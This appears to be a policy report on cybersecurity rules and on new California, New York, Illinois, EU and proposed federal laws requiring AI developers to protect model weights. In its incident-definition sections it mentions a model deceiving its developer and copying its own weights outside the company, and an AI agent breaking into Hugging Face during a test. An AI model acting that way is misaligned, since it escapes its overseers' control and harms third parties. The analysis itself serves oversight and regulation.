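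Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead because attackers' behavior also changes over time. Ransomware attacks on health care providers more than doubled from 2016 to 2021, according to research cited in HealthLeaders' *cyberattacks are killing hospitals*, so such a comparison would have made almost any health care rule adopted in those years look harmful. *The Efficacy of Cybersecurity Regulation* (Thaw, 2013) points out that researchers also can't calculate what share of attacks a firm's defenses stopped, because nobody knows how many attacks there were.

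### Documents and spending

The rules clearly make firms produce documents. In OCR's random audits, about four-fifths of providers, plans and clearinghouses showed at least a token attempt at a risk analysis. Some submitted templates they had bought, which few would have had another reason to buy. The evidence that the rules produce good documents is much weaker, since 86% of the same organizations failed.

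The best evidence on spending comes from European banks. In March 2023 the European Central Bank (ECB) announced that it would test how well large banks could recover from a cyberattack. The test could not directly raise a bank's capital requirements, and the ECB published no individual results, so banks mainly faced close questioning by their supervisors. *Disciplining digital risk* (Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) uses confidential data on the 109 banks involved to examine how they responded.

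The researchers used each bank's characteristics to predict its security spending. They called a bank a "laggard" if its spending in 2020 and 2021 was low compared with that prediction, and about half the banks were laggards. After the announcement, average spending across the sector rose by about 45%. Spending at laggards rose by 81% relative to the other banks, and the increase was concentrated among laggards that supervisors followed up with intensively. Laggards that got little attention from supervisors showed no statistically significant change.

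The 45% figure includes the effect of anything else that made banks spend more in those years. The comparison between the two groups is more reliable, although some of the low-spending banks would probably have caught up anyway, because banks chosen for unusually low spending tend to move back toward the average. The researchers found no sign that the groups were already diverging before the announcement, which partly answers that concern. They measured spending, not breaches, and three of the six work for the ECB.

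The study also tested supervision rather than a new written rule. It suggests that DFS, which examines the firms it regulates, can raise their spending. It is weaker evidence that the HIPAA and FTC rules do the same, because regulators mostly don't observe whether firms follow them.

### Changes in safeguards

Angst and colleagues counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, from antivirus software and firewalls to encryption and iris scans. The median was one in 2005, when most organizations first had to comply with the HIPAA Security Rule, and four from 2010 through 2013. The rule may have contributed to the increase, but so may have cheaper technology, new threats, and the federal money available to hospitals for adopting electronic records. The data don't show whether a hospital used a product everywhere or in only one department.

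Thaw's interviews with security chiefs at large organizations in 2008 and 2009 suggest how laws influence firms' security choices. State breach-notification laws don't require a firm to disclose a breach if the data was encrypted, so firms concentrated on encryption. Thaw compares this to locking a bank vault and leaving the back window open. HIPAA and the financial rules instead made managers rely more on their security experts, who could judge what was "reasonable". But without a clear definition of that word, the experts struggled to justify funding requests. One said the FTC's case against the retailer TJX had helped by showing what a company must not do.

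This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a small group of people whose jobs the rules made more important. It still supports the case for naming a few specific safeguards in a rule, because a security chief can then cite the rule when asking for money.

Whether requiring a safeguard prevents breaches depends on how well the safeguard works. The evidence on multi-factor authentication comes largely from companies with a commercial interest. Meyer, Romero and colleagues at Microsoft, which sells login software, estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023) that it made business accounts more than 99% less likely to be taken over. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023). It found that firms that used multi-factor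 authentication for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack than firms that didn't.

The two results can both be right, because Microsoft counted accounts and Marsh McLennan counted firms. An attacker who can't get past the second login check can look for an account without one, or exploit a software flaw that requires no login. Even the smaller estimate may be too high, since firms that use multi-factor authentication everywhere probably take other precautions too.

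The clinic in the earlier example assumed that multi-factor authentication would cut its chance of a breach by 80%, but Marsh McLennan's figure implies a cut of only about 29%. If the clinic's yearly chance of a breach started at 20%, it would fall to about 14%, and the clinic would still save about $114,000 a year by spending $30,000. But the safeguard would pay for itself only if the starting chance were at least about 5.3%, up from just under 1.9%. A rule requiring multi-factor authentication would therefore still benefit high-risk clinics, but more low-risk clinics would lose money than the original estimate suggested.

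### Comparisons between regulated and unregulated firms

The most favorable estimate for required security programs comes from Thaw, who relied on the order in which laws took effect. HIPAA and the financial security rules mostly came before the state laws that required organizations to report breaches. Thaw analyzed 2,107 US breaches from 2000 through 2010 in DataLossDB, a public database that relied on volunteers. Of these, 810 were at health and financial organizations, which already had to follow security rules, and 1,297 were at other organizations, which mostly didn't. Reports rose as states passed notification laws, then began to fall in about mid-2008. Thaw assumed that every organization knew by then that it had to report breaches, and so attributed any later decline to better security.

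From that point, reports fell nearly four times as fast in the unregulated group. Thaw sees this as evidence for the security rules, reasoning that regulated organizations had already fixed more of their problems and so had less room to improve. He concludes that security rules combined with notification laws may be up to four times as effective as notification laws alone.

The same numbers would fit the opposite conclusion, that regulated organizations improved less because they had settled for superficial compliance. The data can't show which is right because they don't include how secure each group was in 2008. The decline in the regulated group was also small enough that chance could explain it (p = 0.12). Thaw compared declines in the number of breaches, not percentage declines, so the group with more breaches would show a faster fall even if both improved by the same percentage. Thaw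 acknowledges that the ratio changes with the cutoff date, but found a slower decline in the regulated group with every date tested.

In *A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules*, a dissertation, Dinerman (2024) compared publicly traded financial companies with companies in other sectors from 2005 through 2020. Dinerman found statistically significant differences in the likelihood and severity of breaches, and interpreted them as support for regulation. The study used difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change when a rule affects only one of them. But the main financial rules took effect between 2001 and 2003, so the data include no years before them. Other differences between the sectors, such as regular bank examinations, could explain the result.

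Part 500 has more direct support. *What Work?*, a 2021 dissertation by Grindal, used the breach reports that states require to check whether the trend changed after each of four government actions: Massachusetts's data security law, the 2009 federal law that strengthened HIPAA, the FTC's case against Wyndham, and Part 500. Only Part 500 had a measurable effect, with about 27 fewer breaches in the following year.

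The New York result is encouraging, but one positive result in four is not strong evidence. Even if none of the four had worked, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one apparent success, assuming the usual 5% chance of a false positive in each test. If the effect is real, we can't tell from the study which part of Part 500 caused it. Grindal suggests that Part 500 may have done better than the others because of differences in scope, content and penalties. Massachusetts also requires a written security program, so requiring one is probably not enough by itself.

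*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) quotes the researcher Rahul Telang's view that "little empirical evidence supports or disputes" the effectiveness of breach-notification laws. Kesari (2024) has since tested these laws using reports of identity theft, which don't depend on a firm noticing its own breach. Laws that require firms to notify a state regulator reduced those reports by about 10%, according to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, while basic notice requirements and the right to sue had small effects. Together with the European bank study, this suggests that firms respond to a regulator's attention.

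Identity theft reports have their own bias, however. Kesari found that they rose by 4% under laws that require notice even of low-risk breaches. This may be because people who receive a notice check their accounts and report problems they would otherwise have missed. Stolen medical records can also cause harm that never appears in these reports.

### Studies of hospitals

Researchers have studied hospitals more because detailed data exists on the technology they buy. Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study compared hospitals that invested in security before a breach with those that invested in response to one. Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (2013) reports that early investment among 2,386 hospitals over five years was associated with lower failure rates and was more cost-effective. But the benefit was smaller where outside pressure had prompted the investment.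 Hospitals that invest early by choice may be better managed, in which case forcing others to buy the same products would help less.

An earlier study, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), found that rules may help weaker hospitals most. It used data from 243 hospitals to estimate how compliance and breaches affect each other. Compliance improved actual security at hospitals with immature security operations but made no difference at those with mature ones. Among European banks, too, the laggards responded most, although the hospital study relied on perceived compliance rather than an inspector's findings.

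A third study comes closest to testing a signed statement about security. From 2011, hospitals could get federal payments for using electronic records if they attested that they met certain standards, including a security risk analysis. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, compared hospitals that attested with similar ones that didn't. Breaches by outsiders fell at first, but the improvement did not continue the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell, and the researchers found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders. Because the standards also changed how hospitals used electronic records, the study can't isolate the effect of the risk analysis or the signature.

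Angst and colleagues tried to distinguish hospitals that make security part of their daily work from those that adopt it for show. They combined data on more than 5,000 hospitals with data on 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. Across all the hospitals, more security technology was associated with more breaches. At the start of the period, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach.

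The researchers then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The risk stayed roughly flat after 2006 in the group they called "substantive" adopters of technology. It climbed steeply in the group they called "symbolic" adopters, and having more technology made the climb steeper. Symbolic adopters tended to be smaller, older, for-profit or religious, while teaching hospitals were more likely to be substantive adopters.

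The researchers inferred each hospital's group partly from the breaches themselves, without observing how the hospital used its technology. A hospital whose breach risk rose was therefore likely to end up in the symbolic group, so the higher risk in that group is weak evidence that symbolic adoption causes breaches.

Better detection could also explain some of the link between technology and breaches. The researchers checked whether earlier breaches had led hospitals to buy the technology and found that this did not account for the pattern. They suggest that publicity about new security products may attract hackers. The data support the more modest conclusion that the number of security products a hospital has is a poor guide to how safe it is. A regulator that checked only whether a firm had bought the required technology could therefore misjudge the firm's security.

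### Breaches reported to OCR

In its fact sheet on the proposed HIPAA overhaul, HHS said reports of breaches affecting 500 or more people rose 102% from 2018 to 2023. The number of people affected rose about elevenfold, to more than 167 million in 2023. HHS attributed the increases mainly to hacking and ransomware.

In 2024, one attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, affected about 190 million people. *Cybersecurity and hospitals* (Southwick, 2025) reports that fewer people were affected in 2025 than in 2024. The American Hospital Association counted 471 hacking incidents reported to the government by December 12, 2025.

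The long rise in breaches shows that the Security Rule, as OCR enforced it, wasn't enough to offset the growth in attacks. It doesn't show that the rule has no effect, because nobody knows how many breaches there would have been without it. If attempted attacks tripled while the rule halved the share that succeeded, breaches would still rise by 50%. The rule had hardly changed since 2013, so a change in the rule can't explain why reports doubled after 2018.

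The improvement in 2025 is also weak evidence for the rule. The number of people affected can fall sharply just because no attack that year was as large as the one on Change Healthcare.

### Better tests with existing records

OCR's 2016–2017 audits were close to a randomized trial, because chance decided which organizations got a security audit. But the groups are too small to show whether the 63 organizations that got one had fewer breaches in later years as a result. In the data that Angst and colleagues used, about 2% of hospitals had a breach in an average year. At that rate, only one or two of the 63 would have a breach each year. OCR would need about 2,300 organizations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate within a year.

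DFS may be in a better position because firms just above and just below its small-firm limits are much alike, but only the larger ones need penetration tests and a written incident response plan. DFS could compare the incidents that the two groups report, and use their yearly filings to see which firms say they complied. It could also test the 2023 amendments, which the US studies of security rules described above are too early to cover. Ransomware attacks would be the best incidents to count because attackers who want a ransom have to make themselves known. The result would therefore depend less on how well each firm monitors its systems.

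## Laws that require written plans for protecting AI model weights

Training a leading AI model can cost more than $100 million in computing, but anyone who gets hold of its weights can copy them like any other large file. A thief can then run the model on private computers, where the developer can't monitor its use, block requests or cut off access. A little extra training, at far less cost than the original, can also stop the model from refusing dangerous requests.

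The older rules mostly don't cover the theft of model weights. HIPAA and the FTC's rule protect information about patients and customers, so neither requires a notice if a thief takes only weights. Part 500 also protects confidential business information, but only at firms with a New York financial license. The people at risk may have no connection to the developer, such as the patients of a hospital that someone attacks with the stolen model.

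California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large AI developers to write down how they protect their model weights. The European Union requires the protection itself, and Congress is considering a bill that would set federal minimum requirements.

### California: a promise with legal force

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came into force in January 2026. It applies to "frontier models", defined as broadly capable models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Some duties apply to every developer of such a model, but the main one applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates' revenue.

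A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

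One of the ten topics the framework must cover is how the developer secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Modification matters because someone who can alter the weights could make the model misbehave without taking a copy. Internal parties include employees. "Unreleased" most likely describes the weights rather than the model, so the duty should cover the weights of a model that customers can use online but can't download.

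SB 53 requires a developer to "write, implement, [and] comply with" a framework describing its approach to security, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security. Failing to follow the framework is itself a violation, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation that only the state attorney general can seek. By contrast, M.D. Anderson escaped its HIPAA fine partly because the rule required a mechanism for encryption without specifying how consistently the hospital had to enforce it.

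The developer chooses what to promise in its framework. Suppose one company writes that two employees must approve every access to its weights, and another writes that it uses "appropriate access controls". If an engineer at each company accesses the weights without anyone else's approval, the first company has broken its framework and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to be vague, even if its security is good.

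A developer can also change the commitments in its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't require anyone to approve those reasons. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

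The public may not learn much about how developers secure their weights. SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a detailed account of weight security could fall under all four. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't give any official a routine right to read the full text, though the attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

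### New York: a new office inside DFS

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had agreed with legislators to revise it, and signed the revision on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The revision, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

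New York and California both require developers to write a framework covering the same ten topics. New York requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two required frameworks as identical, but a company that wrote only "appropriate access controls" would have more trouble defending that phrase in New York.

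New York's RAISE Act also creates an office within DFS that can tighten the requirements by writing rules. The office can require developers to send it their frameworks or to report more after an incident. It charges large developers for its running costs.

The act gives its most important enforcement power to the attorney general, who alone can sue a developer for breaking its framework. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. DFS can impose fines itself only over the disclosure statement that large developers must file about their ownership and contacts, at $1,000 a day, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes its enforcement authority as broad. The act also doesn't require a yearly certification like the one in Part 500.

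Under the original act, the attorney general could read a developer's unredacted safety plan, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The final text requires the developer to keep the unredacted version but no longer guarantees anyone access to it. The DFS office could restore some of that access by rule.

### Illinois: what starts in 2027 and what starts in 2028

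Illinois became the third state with such a law, and the first to require outside audits, when Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its central duties start a year later.

- **From January 1, 2027:** large developers must file a disclosure statement, and all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, publish a report with each new model, avoid false statements and protect whistleblowers.
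- **From January 1, 2028:** large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, including the part on weights, and hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to begin the audits.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same dates for the framework and audits, but lists only the disclosure statement and whistleblower duties for 2027. The act's sections on incidents and model reports have no date of their own, so they start when the act does. During 2027, a large developer's model reports must therefore summarize risk assessments done under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require, though such a developer should already have one for California.

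The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any material deviations, and assesses internal controls, including whether the managers in charge have enough authority.

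The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. State officials also get the redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who can compare the developer's full plan for protecting model weights with its actual practices.

The audit covers compliance with the act, which requires a developer to follow its framework but sets no standard for the framework's quality. If a company promised weak protection for its weights and provided it, the auditor could truthfully report that it had complied. The audit is mainly useful for catching companies that don't follow their own written plans, as the FTC alleged Equifax did not.

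Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three state laws together set a de facto national standard, since developers of leading models will operate in all three states. But none of the laws requires a framework from a well-funded company that has not yet earned much. A developer with $400 million in revenue could hold weights as dangerous as a larger rival's without having to write one.

### The European Union: a duty to be secure

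Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duty has applied since August 2025.

A European regulator could therefore find a developer's security inadequate even if the developer followed its own plan perfectly. But experts could disagree about what counts as "adequate" just as much as they could about "reasonable" in the LabMD case.

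The Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 makes the duty more specific. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused. The safety and security chapter requires each signatory to set a security goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The signatory must then adopt measures that meet the goal.

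The Code lists expected measures for unreleased weights, including a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, and tight limits on access. A developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same goal. The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing it.

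Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework. The public gets at most a summary. The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the limit would be €300 million, far more than California's $1 million.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the federal *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill came from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). It borrows much of its language from the state laws but adds a minimum standard. Within 180 days of enactment, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue minimum requirements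 for every topic that frameworks must cover, including the security of "nonpublic" weights. That word is clearer than California's "unreleased". The Under Secretary would review the requirements every year.

The bill sorts developers by spending as well as revenue, over the previous three years:

- A **large** developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish and follow a framework and pay for a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois.
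- A **very large** developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It would also have to hire an assessor, licensed by the government, to judge whether the framework and the company's practices are adequate.

The spending test would cover many companies that the states' revenue test leaves out. The assessors could report that a company's protection of its weights was too weak even if it matched the framework, which would fill the gap in the Illinois audit. They would have to report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to explain what it was doing about any recommended repairs, and the assessor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough.

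The assessors would apply a loose standard. Risk reduction is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill gives no method for comparing the two. A developer could argue that an extremely useful model justifies a fairly high chance of theft. The government's minimum requirements would matter more if they named specific safeguards for weights.

A developer could redact its published framework but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text, which none of the three states requires. Collecting the full texts would let a regulator compare companies' security plans and notice the weakest one, but it would also put the most sensitive details of several companies' defenses in one government office, which would become a target for spies.

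### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. As introduced, it would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, but the full text was still unreleased at the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reported that speakers at a Washington conference on December 1 were still debating whether Congress should override state laws at all.

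If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. That probably favors the revised version. Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject federal standards that prevent states from going further and is drafting his own testing and auditing bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes their scope and timing as uncertain because a Republican president would still have to sign them.

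### The five regimes compared

The table covers large developers and uses the FRONTIER bill as introduced.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer must write about weights** | How it "approaches" their security | "In detail", how it "handles" their security | Same as California, from 2028 | Under the Code, a security goal and measures to meet it | How it secures them, subject to federal minimum requirements |
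| **Is following the document a legal duty?** | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 | The Act requires adequate security; the Code is voluntary | Yes |
| **Who may see it** | The public, with redactions | The public, with redactions; the DFS office may ask for copies | The public, with redactions; auditors in full | The AI Office in full; the public at most a summary | The public, with redactions; the Under Secretary and auditors in full |
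| **What the developer may redact** | Trade secrets; details that affect its cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Same | Same | Sensitive details in the public summary | Same as the states, plus its methods for preventing risk |
| **Outside audits** | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | No yearly compliance audit | Yearly; for very large developers, also an assessment at least every six months |
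| **Deadline for incident notices** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Under the Code, 5 days for theft of weights | 72 hours |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation per day |

Because the FRONTIER bill's penalty is daily, a company that sent an incident notice 30 days late could owe up to $30 million under the bill, compared with at most $1 million in California. For a company that only just qualifies as large in California, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

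The bill penalizes false statements only in particular documents, while the three states prohibit materially false statements about a developer's management of catastrophic risk wherever they appear. The bill's penalties cover inaccuracies that a developer knowingly includes in the reports it publishes with new models, false information in a large developer's disclosure statement, and material misrepresentations or omissions in the report that a very large developer sends the government after an assessment.

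### When a theft counts as an incident

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services. These include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, "that results in death or bodily injury". New York and Illinois copied this wording. The FRONTIER bill has almost the same sentence but leaves out the condition about death or injury, so unauthorized access would count as an incident even if no one was hurt.

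Suppose a company finds out on March 10 that a foreign intelligence service has copied its weights, and nobody has been hurt. The FRONTIER bill would require the company to tell the Commerce Department by March 13, while the three state laws wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

In November someone uses the stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The theft has now arguably resulted in a death, so California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers this. But the developer may never discover it, because the thief runs the model on private machines and the developer has no record of what it did. The state might therefore never be notified of the most serious theft of weights in history. Even if it were, the government would have missed months in which it could have warned hospitals or tried to find the copy.

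The other parts of the state definition don't solve the problem. One covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but again only after the harm has happened. California also requires a developer to report an imminent risk of death to the authorities within 24 hours, but only if the event already counts as a critical safety incident.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. It excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. A developer may therefore have to report a model that tricks its monitors and copies its own weights outside the company, but not a spy who steals the same weights.

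The same California law uses a broader definition in its whistleblower protections, where theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". That definition only helps decide which employees are protected, namely those whose jobs involve the risk of such incidents. It doesn't affect what the company must report.

New York's law initially went further than California's. According to the National Law Review, the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 included theft, unauthorized access and "escape of model weights" among its safety incidents, without requiring an injury. The state dropped that language when it aligned its law with California's.

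A narrow definition of reportable incidents has some advantages. "Unauthorized access" could include an engineer opening a file the day after her permission expires. Under the FRONTIER bill, her employer would have 72 hours to report it and could face a penalty of $1 million for each day of delay. Companies might respond by sending the government many trivial reports, or by giving so many employees permission that little of their access would count as unauthorized. Each report would also describe a weakness that other attackers might exploit.

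These problems seem manageable, because the laws cover only a few companies and the report can be short. It would be better to require a report whenever weights left the developer's control, or whenever someone had unauthorized access and the developer can't rule out that they made a copy. That would exclude the engineer if the company could confirm from its logs that she made no copy. The EU's Code comes close to this. It treats the removal of weights as a serious security breach, which a signatory must report within five days. An American company could therefore be required to report a theft to the EU but not to California.

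The injury condition affects loss of control in the same way. In July 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. If that was a loss of control, the FRONTIER bill would require a report, but California would require one under that heading only if someone had died or been injured. Such cases may explain why *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace on implementing SB 53, says California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

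### What developers have promised

The leading developers published frameworks before any law required them to, and their promises about weights differ widely in the 2025 versions.

The security standard Anthropic put into effect in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most other thieves, but not the most capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. Its measures included requiring two people to authorize access to model weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them.

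The speed limit works because weights are very large files. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the system let out only one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them. That would give the security team time to notice. An auditor can also check the limit easily.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead listed types of safeguards. For models with high-risk capabilities, these included layered defenses, strict access limits and outside security audits. Google DeepMind's framework linked each dangerous capability to one of the security levels defined by the research organization RAND. But it presented those levels as recommendations, and argued that they would protect society only if other developers adopted them too. A court would have trouble treating such recommendations as promises.

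A company can also change its promise at a convenient time. About a week before its standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that the standard required it to stop. The company may have had good reasons, since an employee who needs the weights for daily work is extremely hard to stop. SB 53 would now require a company to publish and justify such a change, but would still allow it.

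The law also applies only to the document a developer designates as its framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy as a voluntary one. A company can therefore make cautious promises in the document the state enforces and more ambitious ones elsewhere. It would still be liable for a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, but not just for missing a voluntary goal.

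One of the choices Ziosi identifies for California is how detailed the frameworks should be. For weights, a workable compromise would be for the company to publish the types of attackers it intends to stop and the results of any outside tests, and to give a regulator the exact settings. This would show the public how ambitious the plan was without helping a thief.

### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. The New York and Illinois laws aren't yet in force. The European Commission has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

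In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. The accusation did not involve stolen weights. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own over long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

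A dispute over weight security would probably depend on wording in the same way, but it would be harder for an outsider to start. Anyone can compare a released model with the framework, but only the developer, its employees and perhaps an auditor can see who has access to the weights. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the state laws rely mostly on whistleblowers to reveal that a company isn't guarding its weights as promised.

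## Which parts of the older rules carry over to model weights

The requirement to write a security plan and follow it carried over from the older security rules to the state AI laws. California's law doesn't require fixed safeguards, as the FTC's rule does, or yearly certification, as New York's Part 500 does, and it doesn't provide for routine inspections. Whether those measures would work for model weights depends on how protecting a model differs from protecting customer records.

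### How weights differ from customer records

Unlike a hospital, which guards other people's information, an AI developer guards its own most valuable asset. A closed model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a developer has good reason to protect it without any law. But that gives the developer a reason to prevent only its own losses. In its study of how to secure model weights, RAND (2024) accepts that firms can reasonably set their own security goals when mostly their own finances are at stake, but sees a problem when the rest of society depends on their security.

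Suppose the theft of a model's weights would cost its developer $1 billion and cause $10 billion of harm to other people. Isolating the weights more strictly would cost $200 million a year and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 5%. The developer would lose money on the upgrade, because it would save only $50 million a year on average. Counting everyone's losses, the average saving would be $550 million a year.

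AI developers also face different attackers. Criminals who want money caused most of the cases in which OCR and DFS have penalized firms, but foreign intelligence services have strong reasons to want a leading model. An AI developer's risk assessment therefore has to cover these services, which a clinic's can reasonably omit.

Stolen model weights, like a stolen medical history, can't be cancelled the way a bank cancels a stolen card number. RAND points to a Meta model that leaked online in 2023, and arguably a later one from the French company Mistral, as leaks that nobody could reverse.

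The developer may never learn of a theft, because copying leaves the original in place and a spy doesn't ask for a ransom. As of December 2025, no case of weight theft had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence of good security, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public.

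The small number of developers makes a regulator's job easier. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 developers with published policies, and some of them are too small for the state laws to apply. Even OCR's current audit round, which is small, covers 50 organizations.

A developer publishes its framework on its website, where attackers can read it, and this makes the framework harder to write. A hospital keeps its risk analysis in its files until OCR asks for it.

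### RAND's five security levels

RAND's study describes 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and staging armed break-ins. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts and estimated which kinds of attackers could use each method. They then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
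|---|---|---|
| **SL1** | Amateurs | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, corporate spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people, elite test teams |
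| **SL4** | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, staged attempts to steal the weights |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storing weights, protection equal to that for top-secret information |

The older rules' fixed safeguards would do little to protect model weights, judging by RAND's security levels. The FTC and DFS both require multi-factor authentication, which RAND puts at SL1. Most of the other items on the FTC's list, such as an incident response plan and checks on vendors, appear by SL2. A developer that met all the FTC's requirements for a mortgage broker would still be vulnerable to criminal syndicates and its own employees.

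RAND presents the levels as a guide, not a legal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community.

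### What developers have reached

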